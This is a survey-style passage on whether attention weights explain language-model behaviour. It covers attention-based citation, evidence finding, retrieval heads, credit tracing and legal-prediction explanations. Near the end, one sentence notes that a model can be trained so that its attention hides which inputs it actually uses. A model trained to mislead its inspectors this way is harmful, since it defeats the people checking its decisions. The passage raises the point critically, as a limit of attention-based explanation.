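Some methods use attention to find text that supports an answer, which may not be the text the model used to produce it. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) counts a citation as good if it lets a reader check a statement, even if the model already knew the fact. On two datasets outside the paper's main benchmark, citations chosen by attention were at least 10% better on average than those the models wrote themselves. The attention-based citations partly failed when the answer required complex reasoning, or was short and did not appear word for word in the source.

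In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) look for the evidence in the input that supports a classifier's answer. Their classifiers are made from language models and choose among given answers without writing text. Like AT2, their method learns weights for attention heads, but it learns them from the effect of removing one sentence or table row at a time. It also uses attention from the last few positions of the prompt, which accounts for most of its gain over AT2. On 3,279 questions from seven datasets, it found human-marked evidence more often than ablation methods, AT2 and raw attention did, and it added only 2% to 7% to the running time.

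The method beat leave-one-out deletion in 20 of 24 models, although it had learned from deletion results. The two performed about equally when removing one passage changed the answer a lot. When the text gave the same evidence twice, deletion missed that evidence because removing one copy left the other in place, but attention could still reveal both.

However, the method often found the right evidence when the model gave the wrong answer. This helps someone check the answer, but it may be misleading as an explanation. The model may have attended to the right passage and used it incorrectly, or something else may have caused the mistake. Agreement with human markings can't show which, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

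### Heads that copy from the context

Attention is easiest to interpret when a model copies text from its input. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified "retrieval heads" that copy information from a long context into the answer. The test hides a short passage, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that the needle answers. A head counts as copying a token if the model outputs that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026). A head that copies six of a needle's ten tokens has a retrieval score of 0.6.

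Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026), so averaging over all heads can easily hide them. The 2024 work also found that models kept the same retrieval heads after further training, for example to become chatbots.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that defining retrieval heads by copying can miss heads that find text for the model to paraphrase or reason about, and that heads chosen this way may not work well in other subject areas. The paper instead selects heads by how much attention they pay to relevant text when the model processes a question.

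UNPACK, which traces attention scores to earlier components, can also trace an answer back to input words. Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from the name task. The recipient's name received the most credit in 97% of prompts for GPT-2 small and in every prompt for four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The result depended on more than attention weights. A version that traced credit only through keys ranked the name first in at most 21% of prompts. Another version, which traced keys, queries and values but relied more on the raw weights, ranked it first in 64%. The beginning-of-text marker, an attention sink, often ranked first instead. The most successful version also took into account whether a position's value pointed in the same direction as the attention layer's output. The name's value nearly always did, but the marker's hardly did.

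A method that simply favored the recipient's name would also do well, because the answer is a copy of that name. Chen and colleagues therefore traced support for the wrong name, which appears twice. Its first mention got three times as much credit as the second. This fits the known circuit, in which the second mention marks the name as a repeat. But they tested only this task and did not compare the input scores with gradients or ablation, so it isn't clear that UNPACK would do better than either.

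### Which uses the evidence supports

Attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses. The model computes them anyway, and researchers can use them to narrow thousands of passages or heads to a few. They can then delete the passage or patch the head to see whether the output changes, and they lose only a little time if the guess was wrong.

Attention maps can also help locate copied text if they come from heads that have passed a copying test. The reader can check the result by comparing the model's answer with the source. But a match doesn't prove that the model needed the source, since it may have memorized the same words during training.

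Justifying a decision to the person it affects requires much more. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. One version shows users the sentences with the largest attention weights as those "most responsible" for each prediction. Its design avoids one common problem, because a separate encoder processes each sentence by itself, so each weight belongs to only one sentence.

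Even so, a weight doesn't show whether a sentence counted for or against the prediction. For example, one section of the Indian Penal Code covers the forgery of wills and certain other documents. A sentence stating that the forged document was not a will could get a large weight while making that section less likely to apply. Pawar and colleagues also evaluated their explanations with counterfactual tests, which are more relevant to a justification than the weights are.

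Attention weights are even harder to interpret in large language models, and Pruthi and colleagues showed that someone can train a model so that they hide which inputs it uses. A person refused a loan or charged under a particular law needs to know which facts would have changed the outcome. Attention maps can suggest which facts to test, but finding out which ones matter requires changing them and running the model again.
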